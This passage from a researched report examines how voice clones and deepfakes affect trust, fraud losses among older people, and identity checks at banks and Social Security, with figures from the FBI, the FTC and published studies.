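Politicians usually have a press office and a chance to reply, but other people can find it much harder to get a hearing when someone calls their evidence fake. Ternovski and colleagues recount that in 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad with a deepfake of them vaping. The officer who arrested her had judged the video fake with his "naked eye", but forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had altered it.

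Listening experiments suggest which honest voices are most likely to be doubted. Bhatti and colleagues' participants tended to label flat or emotionally restrained speakers as AI and expressive ones as human, and some became suspicious of voices that were too smooth and clear. On the telephone this could help scammers, since a listener might believe a sobbing clone but doubt a daughter calling calmly from a hospital. Familiarity may matter too. Lavan and colleagues' British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent rather than an American one, whether the voice was real or AI-generated.

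People who use AI for innocent reasons may also lose other people's trust. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,000 people on video retouching, replaced backgrounds and avatars. These tools reduced trust between people and confidence in their judgments of each other. Someone who blurs the background to hide a messy bedroom in a job interview may look less trustworthy for it.

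A platform's label can spread one person's doubt to other users. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that mistaken AI labels may be more common for some languages and cultures than others, and that they can lead a platform to demote or remove genuine material. It also warns that users may report a recording as a deepfake for strategic reasons. The paper doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

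In a conflict, doubts about a recording are also hard to separate from doubts about the people who posted it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of comments on footage from Sudan, used a single label for distrust of the footage and distrust of the story around it, because viewers were reacting to both. It used another label for people who didn't care whether the footage was fake. Better detection software would do little to help a witness whose audience had already chosen a side.

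### Is it healthy to doubt everything?

Something similar has already happened with phone calls. Many people stopped answering unknown numbers because of automated sales and scam calls. This is sensible for each person, but a call from a hospital switchboard looks much like a robocall on the screen. So does a call from a pollster, a plumber returning an enquiry, or a contact tracer trying to reach someone exposed to an infection. Large organisations can also send letters or texts, but a small business may lose the customer.

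A doctor whose call went unanswered could leave a voicemail, and the patient could listen to it and decide whether to call back. Voice clones make voicemail less useful because the message itself may be fake. The patient now has to look up the clinic's number separately, which takes longer, and some patients won't bother.

Xavier, who wants organisations to treat every voice and image as potentially fake until someone has checked it, would consider that extra step worthwhile. The arithmetic partly supports him. At Barrington and colleagues' error rates, the listeners in the example doubt 323 genuine calls and catch 6 clones. If each of those clones would have cost a family $15,000, as Brightwell's caller did, doubting the calls saves about $280 per genuine call doubted. With one clone per 1,000 calls instead of ten, the saving is still about $28. A two-minute call to the relative's usual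 number costs much less than that. The experiments also give little sign that people are becoming generally cynical. False claims that something was fake did not change trust in the media, and Lavan and colleagues' listeners still leaned towards calling voices human, even when half the voices were clones.

This is a good argument for checking, but a much weaker one for relying on suspicion. If calling back is quick and easy, it makes sense to do so whenever a relative urgently asks for money, however natural the voice sounds. The listener then doesn't have to detect a fake, and even the four in ten clones that sound real enough to pass would fail. The benefit disappears when doubt leads people to hang up and do nothing, since one ignored emergency could easily do more harm than all the scams they avoid.

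Call-backs are also least dependable in some of the emergencies that scammers imitate. A daughter who calls after a car crash may be using a stranger's phone because hers is broken, so her mother will get no answer if she calls the number she knows.

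## Are older people easier to deceive, or do they lose more when deceived?

Distress scams are also called grandparent scams, a name that implies the victims will be old. Senate Aging Committee staff make the same assumption when they call seniors "highly susceptible" to AI-generated scams. Their evidence is mostly about how much money older people lose, which doesn't show how easily they are fooled. Older people may lose more because criminals contact them more often or because they have more to steal.

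Four things determine how much someone loses to fraud in the end:

lasting loss = attempts received × share that succeed × average loss per success × share never recovered

The only measure of how easy a person is to deceive is the share of deception attempts that succeed. That share is very hard to measure because nobody has a full record of failed attempts.

### Losses rise with age

Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and reported losing $7.748 billion. That is an average of about $38,500 per complaint, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. These averages are the FBI's loss totals divided by its complaint counts for each age group.

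| Loss per complaint, 2025 | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $5,000 | $11,100 | $17,700 | $29,600 | $38,500 |
| Investment | $26,700 | $51,400 | $83,900 | $136,900 | $207,900 |
| Confidence and romance (includes distress scams) | $13,300 | $17,000 | $24,800 | $35,100 | $57,300 |
| Government impersonation | $14,800 | $15,100 | $9,000 | $15,000 | $47,900 |
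| Tech support | $15,000 | $24,500 | $50,400 | $51,400 | $48,800 |
| Business email compromise | $36,600 | $98,600 | $122,700 | $125,900 | $124,400 |

Savings probably explain much of why older people lose more when deceived. A scammer who persuades people to hand over everything will get far more from someone who has saved for forty years than from someone who has just started work. Average losses to investment fraud and romance scams rise with every decade of age. But the loss per complaint hardly changes after the forties in business email compromise, where the money usually belongs to an employer.

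Savings can't be the whole explanation, though. Losses to tech support scams also level off in the forties, even though those victims mostly pay with their own money. In government impersonation scams, the average loss is almost the same for people in their fifties as for people in their twenties, then more than triples. One possible reason is that Americans can generally withdraw money from retirement accounts without a tax penalty from the age of 59½. Older people may also be more frightened of a supposed official, or a few enormous losses may have distorted the average.

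Between 2024 and 2025, losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose by 59 per cent and complaints by 37 per cent, but the two increases came largely from different crimes. Phishing complaints from this age group more than doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064, accounting for almost half of the additional complaints. Phishing made up only 1 per cent of the group's losses, however, while investment fraud accounted for nearly three-fifths of the additional losses. Many of the new complainants therefore probably lost little or nothing.

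Most older people who lose money to fraud lose far less than $38,500. In the FTC's reports for 2024, which mostly exclude IC3 complaints, people aged 60 and over who lost money had a median loss of $900. Their average loss was about $22,000, because the 5 per cent of loss reports that involved more than $100,000 accounted for 68 per cent of the money. Without those reports, the average would be about $7,400. Relative to population, older adults were nearly twice as likely as younger ones to report losing more than $100,000.

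The median loss was higher for people aged 80 and over, at $1,650. This may be partly because of who files the reports. Someone else, such as an adult child or a carer, filed about 16 per cent of the reports for this age group, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for people in their twenties to fifties. When someone else filed for a person aged 80 or over, the median loss was $6,000. Families may be more likely to step in when the loss is large, which would push up the overall median for this age group.

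### Do older people fall for more scams?

Older people don't seem to encounter more scams online than anyone else. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Pew Research Center, 2025), a survey of 9,397 American adults, found that about three-quarters of those in each age group under 65 had experienced an online scam or attack, compared with 66 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The survey's focus on online scams limits its usefulness here, because people aged 80 and over report losing the most money to scams that begin with a phone call. A 2013 survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, a financial education charity, found, however, that older Americans were especially likely to be targeted and to lose money when targeted (cited in DeLiema et al., 2018).

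The FTC's reports suggest that older people are deceived less often. Relative to population, they reported losing money at a lower rate than people aged 18 to 59, and reported far more scams that had cost them nothing. *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults* (DeLiema and Witt, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same database, found that older people who complained were less likely to have lost money than people aged 30 and under, but that older victims lost hundreds of dollars more on average. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, or more inclined to report a scam that failed. Shame could also stop some older victims from reporting a loss.

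Whether older adults are more likely than younger ones to report losing money depends on the type of scam. They were five times as likely to report losing money to a tech support scam and nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a prize or lottery scam, but less than 40 per cent more likely for romance scams and government impersonation. Younger adults were more likely to report losses to online shopping fraud, fake jobs and investment scams, although investment scams took more money from older adults than any other type of scam did.

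Researchers have questioned for years the stereotype that older people are easier to deceive. *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence* (Ross, Grossmann and Schryer, 2014) reviewed studies of how common consumer fraud is at different ages. It found no clear sign that fraud was more common among older people and some evidence that it was less common, though the evidence was too flawed to prove this. Psychologists had inferred that older people must fall victim more often because their memory and reasoning decline in laboratory tests. Ross and colleagues objected that experience, and changes in how people shop and take risks, could protect older people in everyday life. Ten years later, *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) still found no consensus.

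The most widely cited estimate is that fraud affects 5.4 per cent of older people each year, or about one in 18. It comes from *Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017), which combined 12 American surveys with 41,711 participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 7.6 per cent. Surveys that described specific kinds of fraud found about twice as many victims (7.1 per cent) as surveys that asked one general question (3.6 per cent), perhaps because people don't think of a worthless investment as "fraud" until an interviewer describes it. Burnes and colleagues believe the true rate is higher than their estimate. But the estimate doesn't cover younger people, so it can't show that older people are unusually vulnerable.

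A newer estimate comes from *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026), which used a long-running survey of Americans over 50. The share who said they had been a victim of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0 per cent in 2008 to 10.2 per cent in 2022. This survey question also didn't specify whether a failed attempt counted, so some respondents may have included scams they had spotted.

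*Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* may reconcile the low rates of victimisation with the laboratory evidence of decline. Older people in that study suffered less fraud overall because they used the internet and shopped online less. When the researchers compared people with similar online habits, older people were more likely to be victims. Suppose, for illustration, that an older person gets 10 phishing emails a year and falls for 3 per cent of them, while a younger person gets 30 and falls for 2 per cent. The younger person will be deceived twice as often, although the older one is easier to deceive. If this is right, older people will lose some of their protection as more of their banking and shopping moves online.

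### What happens when researchers run the scam

Surveys miss victims who don't know they were deceived or won't admit it. To avoid this problem, Yu, Mottola and colleagues ran a mock scam for *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023). They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and used its name to contact 644 people around Chicago whose average age was nearly 86. Letters, emails and phone calls from a live agent warned of unusual activity on files linked to the recipients' Social Security and Medicare benefits.

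| Response to the phone calls and letters | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who spoke to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answered nor called in | 441 | 68.5% | n/a |
| Spoke to the agent but were sceptical | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Spoke to the agent without scepticism | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

Nearly three-quarters of the 106 who cooperated gave away personal information, and almost 5 per cent of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The headline figure of 16.4 per cent understates how vulnerable the group was, because it includes people who never answered the phone among those who weren't deceived. About 14 per cent of both those who never answered and those who cooperated had dementia, compared with only 4 per cent of the sceptics. Not answering protected people who might not have spotted the scam, but it would also have stopped a real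 agency from reaching more than two-thirds of the participants with a genuine warning.

However, the "without scepticism" category includes people who only confirmed that they hadn't changed their account, which is a reasonable answer if the caller is real. The study also had no younger group, so we don't know whether 40-year-olds would have done better.

*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that susceptibility rises with age. Over 30 days, the researchers sent 60 simulated phishing emails to each of 182 adults aged 18 to 90, who didn't know which emails came from the study. Older participants were more susceptible, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and computer knowledge. They were also worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones in a separate laboratory test. Everyone over 55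 had passed a screening test for normal cognition, so dementia doesn't explain the result.

The scoring was crude, however. Participants got one point each for opening an email, clicking a link and submitting information at least once during the month, so a retired person who opens all their email would score a point without being fooled. The study also found the greatest vulnerability in older people with both weak working memory and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but only 46 participants carried the variant. Earlier experiments with simulated emails had also found more susceptibility at older ages, but laboratory results had differed, and in one study younger adults gave sensitive information to fake websites more readily. The evidence supports some increase in susceptibility to phishing with age, but it doesn't justify treating everyone over 60 as easy to fool.

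In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by AI to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent 268 emails in all, one to three per person, and 12 volunteers (11 per cent) each clicked a link in one email. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, which describes the same test, it used nine different emails, five of which drew clicks.

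Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", but clicking a link doesn't mean they would have lost anything. The link led straight to a page explaining the study, so we can't know how many would have become suspicious before entering a bank password. The volunteers also knew that they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The study had no younger volunteers or human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether age or AI made a difference. Senate Aging Committee staff cite a much higher click rate, 54 per cent, for automated phishing emails in other research, but those emails were tailored to their targets.

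One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but that his bank had declined the transaction. A younger person might have made the same mistake, but the physician could have found it much harder to replace the money.

### Less time to make up the loss

A 25-year-old who loses $5,000 can replace it in about two years by saving $200 a month. Replacing $38,500 at that rate takes 16 years, and a retired person may have no wages to save from. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* notes that older people may also need their savings to pay for health insurance. The same loss can therefore harm an older person more than a younger one, even if both are equally easy to deceive.

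In the most serious cases, victims have lost their homes or retirement savings. Abigail Ruvalcaba, a 66-year-old Californian, believed she was in a relationship with a television actor after scammers sent her deepfake videos of him. Senate Aging Committee staff report that she sent them more than $81,000, then sold her home for far less than it was worth and gave them most of the proceeds. Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old, lost more than $690,000 of his retirement savings after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk recommend an investment.

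Victims who try to recover their money risk being defrauded again. In a recovery scam, criminals pose as lawyers or officials and offer to get stolen money back for a fee. People aged 60 and over filed 2,529 complaints about these scams with IC3 in 2025 and reported losing $540 million, though the FBI warns that the total may include money lost in the original fraud.

Victims' health often suffers too. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* lists greater dependence on others, more hospital stays and more admissions to long-term care among the consequences. Some of the link probably runs the other way, since illness and memory loss can make a person easier to defraud. The distress can be severe at any age. An FBI programme that contacts people during cryptocurrency scams had notified more than 8,100 victims by the end of 2025 and referred 80 of them for suicide intervention, according to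 Senate Aging Committee staff.

### The price of looking vulnerable

A 30-year-old who buys shoes from a fake website feels foolish, but an 80-year-old may worry that the family will see the mistake as a sign of dementia and take over the bank account. Yu and colleagues give this fear of losing independence as one reason older victims stay silent. Hiding the loss protects their independence, but it also means nobody helps them try to recover the money or warns them about the next scam.

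Governments and banks can also take away some of older people's independence. American lawmakers have authorised financial institutions to monitor older customers' accounts closely and freeze them quickly, but Toomey (2023) points out in *The Age of Fraud* that they did so without thoroughly understanding whether older people fall victim more often. A freeze may protect someone's life savings. But if age triggers the scrutiny, older customers who have never been deceived will face more questions and delays than younger ones making the same payment. The loss figures better support checking unusually large payments, whatever the customer's age, because a small number of six-figure losses account for most of the money lost.

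Many older people restrict themselves before anyone else does. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a retirement community in the north-eastern United States. Some couldn't believe they would fall for a fake voice. Others, especially those who had been scammed before, were afraid of making a mistake, and many had stopped answering unknown callers. One participant followed a grandson's advice that "if it's that important, they'll leave a message". But participants also said that ignoring every unknown caller had made them miss important information, including urgent medical notices.

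Honest callers then have to work harder. In *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, a community coordinator said fear of scams made it harder to recruit study participants. The researchers left several voicemails, explained who they were and told people when to expect the next call, but this had limited success. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a Hong Kong study, one older man interviewed had hung up on a caller from "the government" who asked for personal details. He had no way to know whether the call was genuine. Even FTC staff find it hard to convince older people that they are genuine when they phone those who appear to be in the middle of a scam by someone posing as the FTC.

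### Grandchildren as helpers and victims

All the protections that LaRubbio and colleagues' participants described depended partly on younger relatives. Grandchildren gave advice about unknown callers, families agreed on code words, and participants planned to call a relative if they became suspicious. One woman asked a caller who claimed to be her grandson which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up. But she had to become suspicious first, and several participants pointed out that calling a relative doesn't help if nobody answers.

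This help takes relatives' time. A daughter may have to leave a meeting to confirm that she isn't in jail, or spend an evening going through her father's bank statements. Helping can also strain the relationship, because a grandson who checks every payment is also supervising his grandparent.

LaRubbio and colleagues describe distress scams as "dual victimization" because the older person loses money and the relative whose voice or face the criminals copy unknowingly becomes part of the fraud. This description is reasonable, but the researchers didn't interview any grandchildren, so the focus groups can't show how the younger victims feel. A granddaughter might feel guilty about having posted the video that the scammers used, or might be angry only at the scammers.

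The researchers want schools and social media campaigns to encourage young people to discuss scams with older relatives and agree on a code word. That would give grandchildren more of the work, although they have no more control over voice-cloning tools than their grandparents do. It would also do little for older people who have no children or grandchildren or have lost touch with them. Scams that imitate a grandchild's voice may not work on these people, but they have nobody to call for advice when someone claims to be from the bank.

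## What happens to people who rely on the phone when a voice no longer proves identity?

An older person with no grandchild to ask can still check whether a caller is really from the bank, usually by hanging up, finding the bank's number independently and ringing back. These checks often depend on digital literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information with phones, computers and the internet.

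The European Union estimates how many people have basic digital skills by asking what they do online. To qualify, people must have done at least one activity in each of five areas (information, communication, creating content, safety and problem solving). By that measure, 40 per cent of people in the EU lacked basic skills in 2025, although 93 per cent used the internet every week, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The share among all adults is probably higher, because the indicator covers only people aged 16 to 74, according to Cedefop's *Adults (16-74 year-olds) with at least basic digital skills (%)*. The indicator also records what people have done, not how well they did it, so someone with "basic skills" may still be unable to spot a false web address.

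People aged 65 to 74 still lag behind other adults, though the gap has narrowed (Romano, *The digital divide in later life*, 2026). But about a quarter of people aged 16 to 24 also lack basic digital skills, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026).

Other people lack the equipment. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of UK adults have no internet at home, and that 83 per cent of those are 65 or older. Since people of that age make up a little under a quarter of adults, roughly one in five of them has no home internet. Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation 2026* (2026) counts 2.2 million people offline, who are 2.5 times as likely to have a low income as people who are comfortable online. Among UK internet users, 18 per cent go online only by smartphone,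 ISPreview reports. Most of them say they never feel disadvantaged, but many smartphone users find tasks such as filling in forms harder on a phone than on a computer.

Low digital literacy could raise or lower a person's fraud losses, since people who do little online meet fewer scams there but may be worse at checking the ones that reach them. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' phishing experiment, older people were more susceptible even after the analysis adjusted for computer skills, income and education, so poor computer skills don't fully explain the difference. But the experiment didn't measure losses, so it can't show how much money better skills would save.

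### What "verify it yourself" asks of people

Suppose a woman with a landline and an old smartphone gets a call about suspicious activity on her bank account. She can ring the number on the back of her card, which takes no digital skill. If the caller claims to be from a hospital or a delivery company, she has no card with a number on it and will probably have to search online. She then has to tell the official site from advertisements and from pages where criminals have posted their own phone numbers.

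Someone who calls back may have to prove who she is, and honest people can fail these tests. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander, "Georgia", who rang her bank about her statements and couldn't pass its identity check. She found the staff member's accent hard to understand and said anyone would have struggled with the first question. She lost access to online banking and said the call made her feel like a scammer. The bank had breached no duty by asking the questions, even though they wrongly flagged a genuine customer.

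If someone sends the woman a link, she has to know which part of the web address shows who owns the site. That part comes immediately before the first single slash, so an address can begin with her bank's name and belong to somebody else. She will see the bank's name first because she reads from left to right, and a narrow phone screen may hide the rest.

An authentication app avoids some of these problems by producing short-lived sign-in codes. But she has to install the app, connect it to her account and enter each code before it expires. Her old phone may not run the app, and if she replaces the phone without transferring the app's settings, she may lose access to the account.

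Finally, a company may ask her to photograph an identity document. To set up an online account with Social Security, the US system of retirement and disability benefits, people need a smartphone and must upload pictures of a valid photo ID and usually a selfie, according to AARP's *How to Verify Your Identity With Social Security*. This typically takes 10 to 15 minutes, but it can take much longer if the camera blurs small print. Someone who has stopped driving may no longer have a valid licence to photograph.

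### Banks that still accept a voice

Some banks let customers skip these steps by recognising their voices. The software stores a numerical description of each customer's voice, much like the one a cloning system extracts, and accepts callers whose voices match it closely enough. A good clone reproduces the traits the software measures, so it may be accepted too.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free cloning service, and after some adjustments the clone passed the bank's voice check, letting him see his balance and recent transactions. This showed that a voice match wasn't proof of identity, though a single test by the account's owner can't establish how often criminals succeed. In July 2025 Sam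 Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "crazy" that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints, as Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) recounts. Altman also co-founded a company that makes an iris-scanning identity system, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives to voiceprints.

Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, was still using voice recognition that November. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*, a ruling on a complaint by "Mr S", describes how Halifax refused to enrol him and wouldn't tell him why. He had to use another method to prove his identity. He had also asked the bank to record a disability, though the ruling doesn't link this to the refusal. The ombudsman accepted that voice recognition doesn't work for every customer and that Halifax could keep its security criteria secret.

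Banks can't simply turn off voice recognition, because they still need a way to identify callers. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are working on additional verification. Automated detection could spare honest callers some of these extra checks, but ABA Banking Journal (2026) warns that fixed-rule systems often produce many false alarms and that human reviewers can't keep up with call volume. Banks could compromise by accepting a voice match for low-risk requests, such as asking for opening hours or a replacement card sent to the existing address, and asking for more proof before revealing a balance or moving money.

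### When Social Security stopped trusting the phone

Before April 2025, people could phone the US Social Security Administration to change the bank account that received their benefits. They proved their identity by answering questions about personal details in the agency's records, and the agency never relied on the sound of a caller's voice.

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop accepting these answers for direct deposit changes and new benefit claims. People who couldn't use an online account would have to prove their identity at a local office (*Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements and Expedites Direct Deposit Changes*, 2025). The agency said criminals could answer the questions using stolen personal information (*What to Know about Proving Your Identity*, 2025). Neither document mentions voice cloning, so the case isn't evidence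 of the burden caused by cloning. It does show that when an institution stops trusting the phone for any reason, the burden falls on people who can't use the online alternative.

Fortune (2025) reported that an internal memo estimated the plan would send 75,000 to 85,000 more people to offices each week, or about 4 million a year. CBPP's *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits* reports that more than four in ten retirees applied for benefits by phone. CBPP, a policy institute that opposed the plan, estimated that 6 million older Americans live more than a 45-mile round trip from an office. Nearly 8 million have a medical condition or disability that makes travel difficult. Offices were losing staff at the same time.

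The agency then retreated in stages:

- **26 March 2025:** It exempted disability, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income claims from the in-person rule, in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025).
- **14 April:** It allowed people to complete all types of claim by phone, with in-person checks only for claims that its software flagged as suspicious, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Flips Again on Phone Claims* (2025).
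- **28 April:** It allowed direct deposit changes by phone again, but only for callers who could get a one-time code from their online account.
- **July:** It planned to require the code for four more services, including address changes, and estimated that this would send 3.4 million more people to offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). After objections from AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, and other groups, it made the code optional for those services.

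"They change their mind daily," Jessica LaPointe, who leads a union council for field office staff, told Government Executive (2025).

By March 2026 the stricter checks applied only to direct deposit changes, according to the Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in the US government's official journal. A person who phones to make such a change joins a queue for a callback. When a staff member calls back, the person signs in to their online account, generates an eight-digit code and reads it out. Anyone without an account has to create one, ask their bank to make the change or visit an office.

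This process resembles some of the scams it is meant to prevent. The staff member who calls back may text or email a link to the sign-in page. But in its April 2025 guidance, the agency said it would never text people to confirm their identity and told them to ignore any such message. People who have just called the agency have reason to expect a callback, though a cautious person could still follow the guidance and ignore a genuine link.

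The notice estimates what will happen each year to people who ask to change their direct deposit.

| Outcome | People a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the code by phone | 528,626 | 20.0% |
| Try the code by phone and fail | 26,343 | 1.0% |
| Drop out and use another method | 2,084,532 | 79.0% |
| Use the code at an office | 395 | under 0.1% |

People can still use the phone in principle, but the agency expects only about one in five to use it successfully. Some of the others will make the change online or through their bank. The notice doesn't give the number who will have to visit an office. For the rule as it stood in April 2025, CBPP's *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices* reports an agency estimate of nearly 2 million a year.

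### How much fraud did the phone checks miss?

The old phone checks did let thieves through. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025) estimated that unauthorised changes made through the agency's national phone number in the last three months of 2023 diverted $2.2 million from about 1,200 people. By April 2025 the agency had not recovered about $2 million of it. One man lost a $1,343 retirement payment. The agency put a fraud block on his record, but somebody got past it the following May and diverted another payment. The agency replaced both, but a retiree living from one payment to the next could miss the rent while waiting.

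The auditors also listened to calls from 225 people in October 2024 and found that staff hadn't properly verified 77 of them, or 34 per cent, under the old rules. They found no stolen payments among those 77. The result supports stronger controls, but better training and enforcement might have fixed much of the problem without requiring callers to go online.

The auditors' figures also suggest that fraudulent changes were rare. Staff at the national number made about 75,000 direct deposit changes in October 2024. If the volume was similar a year earlier, thieves were behind about one change in 190. The agency found that 40 per cent of direct deposit fraud was associated with phone calls, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). In March 2025, Elon Musk had wrongly claimed that 40 per cent of calls to the agency were fraudulent.

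Opponents of the rule can also make fraud sound too small. CBPP points out that direct deposit fraud takes less than 0.01 per cent of benefits, but with $1.5 trillion in benefits, that could still be almost $150 million.

The time people spend on the current process may be worth more than the phone fraud it prevents, even if it stops all such fraud. The agency values that time at $28.5 million a year, based on $23.47 an hour, while the auditors' estimate comes to about $9 million a year in diverted payments. The comparison is rough. The auditors looked only at the national number and at cases where someone reported a missing payment, so they probably missed some fraud. Callers also had to wait under the old system, so not all of the $28.5 million is a new cost. But that figure covers only waiting and making the change, not travelling to an office.

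The case for checking new claims was much weaker. In spring 2025, the agency held phone claims for three days to run anti-fraud software. It found two probably fraudulent claims out of more than 110,000, while retirement claims took 25 per cent longer to process. The holds added up to at least 330,000 days of delay. Lee Dudek, a senior adviser at the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, but this figure included internet transactions and direct deposit changes. The checks may also have deterred some criminals from applying by phone, who wouldn't appear in the count of two. The agency changed the three-day hold in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

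### People who can't use a visual check

Many of the stricter alternatives to the phone are designed for people who can see. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people (given as 13 in some parts of the paper) about identity checks for government services and analysed 219 Reddit posts. Eleven of the 16 were totally blind.

One participant said she left a sign-in page to get an emailed code and had to start again with a new code when she returned. Another repeatedly failed to upload a picture of her ID, so she could no longer get her benefit letters online. Visiting an office didn't necessarily help. One woman had to bring a friend because the terminal had no Braille or raised buttons, and she had to say her Social Security number out loud.

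A check can therefore make someone less secure. The friend learns the number, and anyone else in the waiting room might too. Oommen and Sharma found similar workarounds, such as letting a sighted volunteer control the person's device. A fraud team may record a successful verification without knowing that the applicant had to give private information to a stranger.

Several participants preferred to deal with Social Security by phone because a call doesn't require sight. If a voice no longer counts as evidence of identity, a bank or agency may ask for a selfie or a photo of a document instead, and some blind people will then need help with something they used to do alone. One participant, who couldn't switch to a camera as easily as a sighted customer could, worried that voice verification might be "precisely the channel most vulnerable to AI-driven attack".

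The study is small and had no sighted comparison group, so it can't show how much more often blind people fail these checks. Sighted people on Reddit complained about the same login system. But the interviews show that a check's design matters as well as its type. One participant could use Apple's Face ID because it guided him with sounds and vibrations. He found the face check by ID.me, one of the two services that verify identities online for Social Security, much less accessible.

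### Keeping another way in

The participants' most consistent request was for more than one way to prove who they are. One had verified his identity with a private company by showing his documents to a person on a video call, and said this option was almost never available. ID.me offers a video call as an alternative to its selfie video, according to AARP, so some people who need human help may not know it is available. A call with an agent who can say "move the card to the left" would also suit many sighted people with poor digital skills, if they have a camera and a good connection.

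Social Security makes a narrow exception for people in "dire need" who can't get a code or travel to an office. A manager can allow them to change their direct deposit after they answer the old security questions. The agency decides each case individually, so callers have to explain their problem persuasively to a stranger on the phone. In Alaska, where some communities have no road to an office, the agency has sent mobile teams to help people in person, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026).

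Institutions can also run checks that require nothing from the caller. When it announced the stricter rules, Social Security said it would adopt a Treasury service that verifies bank accounts instantly. It could also send warnings to the old address as well as the new one when someone changes a record. In October 2023 someone called the agency and changed both the bank account and the address on a Nebraska woman's record. The agency mailed notice of the new bank account to the new address, in North Carolina, so she never received it. A second letter to Nebraska, which she could have read without a smartphone, might have alerted her before her $1,084 payment went missing.

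## Are non-English speakers less protected?

A warning letter helps only people who can read it. *El español pierde peso en el Gobierno de Trump* (Velázquez, 2026) cites a Migration Policy Institute estimate that 27.4 million people in the United States had limited English in 2025. Some of them will struggle to understand a bank's fraud warnings, use its phone menu or fill in an official complaint form.

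In Hungary, banks and police communicate in Hungarian, but the software they buy to detect fake voices may have been trained mostly on English recordings.

### When bad grammar gave scammers away

Clumsy grammar used to expose many scams from abroad. A criminal who knew no Icelandic had to use poor machine translation or pay someone fluent, which was hardly worthwhile for a language with fewer than 400,000 speakers. Generative AI can now write fluent messages in many languages and keep the conversation going when someone replies.

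Fake speech has spread beyond the largest languages too. To test detection software, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected fake clips of politicians and celebrities in 14 languages, including Hebrew, Hungarian and Ukrainian, from seven social media platforms. The clips weren't scam calls, but a scammer could use similar tools.

The language barrier protected people only from scammers who didn't speak their language. Japanese criminals were posing as relatives on the phone long before voice cloning, and machine translation had been improving for years before chatbots became popular. If AI removed an important protection, scams from abroad should have grown faster after 2023 in small languages than in languages foreign criminals already spoke. National fraud totals can't show whether this happened, since reported losses fell in Australia and rose in the United States in 2024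 although both countries speak English. A fair test would count foreign scams in the local language separately, before and after 2023.

Mistakes in English were never as useful a clue to fraud for immigrants who read little English, because they won't notice them. The clue also made honest people look suspicious, and this may now be its main effect. A plumber who writes invoices in imperfect English could look more suspicious than a scammer who uses a chatbot.

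### Do detectors miss more fakes in other languages?

Researchers usually judge detection software by its equal error rate. The software scores each clip for how artificial it sounds, and whoever runs it chooses a cut-off above which a clip counts as fake. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where missed fakes and false alarms are equally common:

share of fakes missed = share of genuine clips flagged = equal error rate

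Zero is perfect, and 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin.

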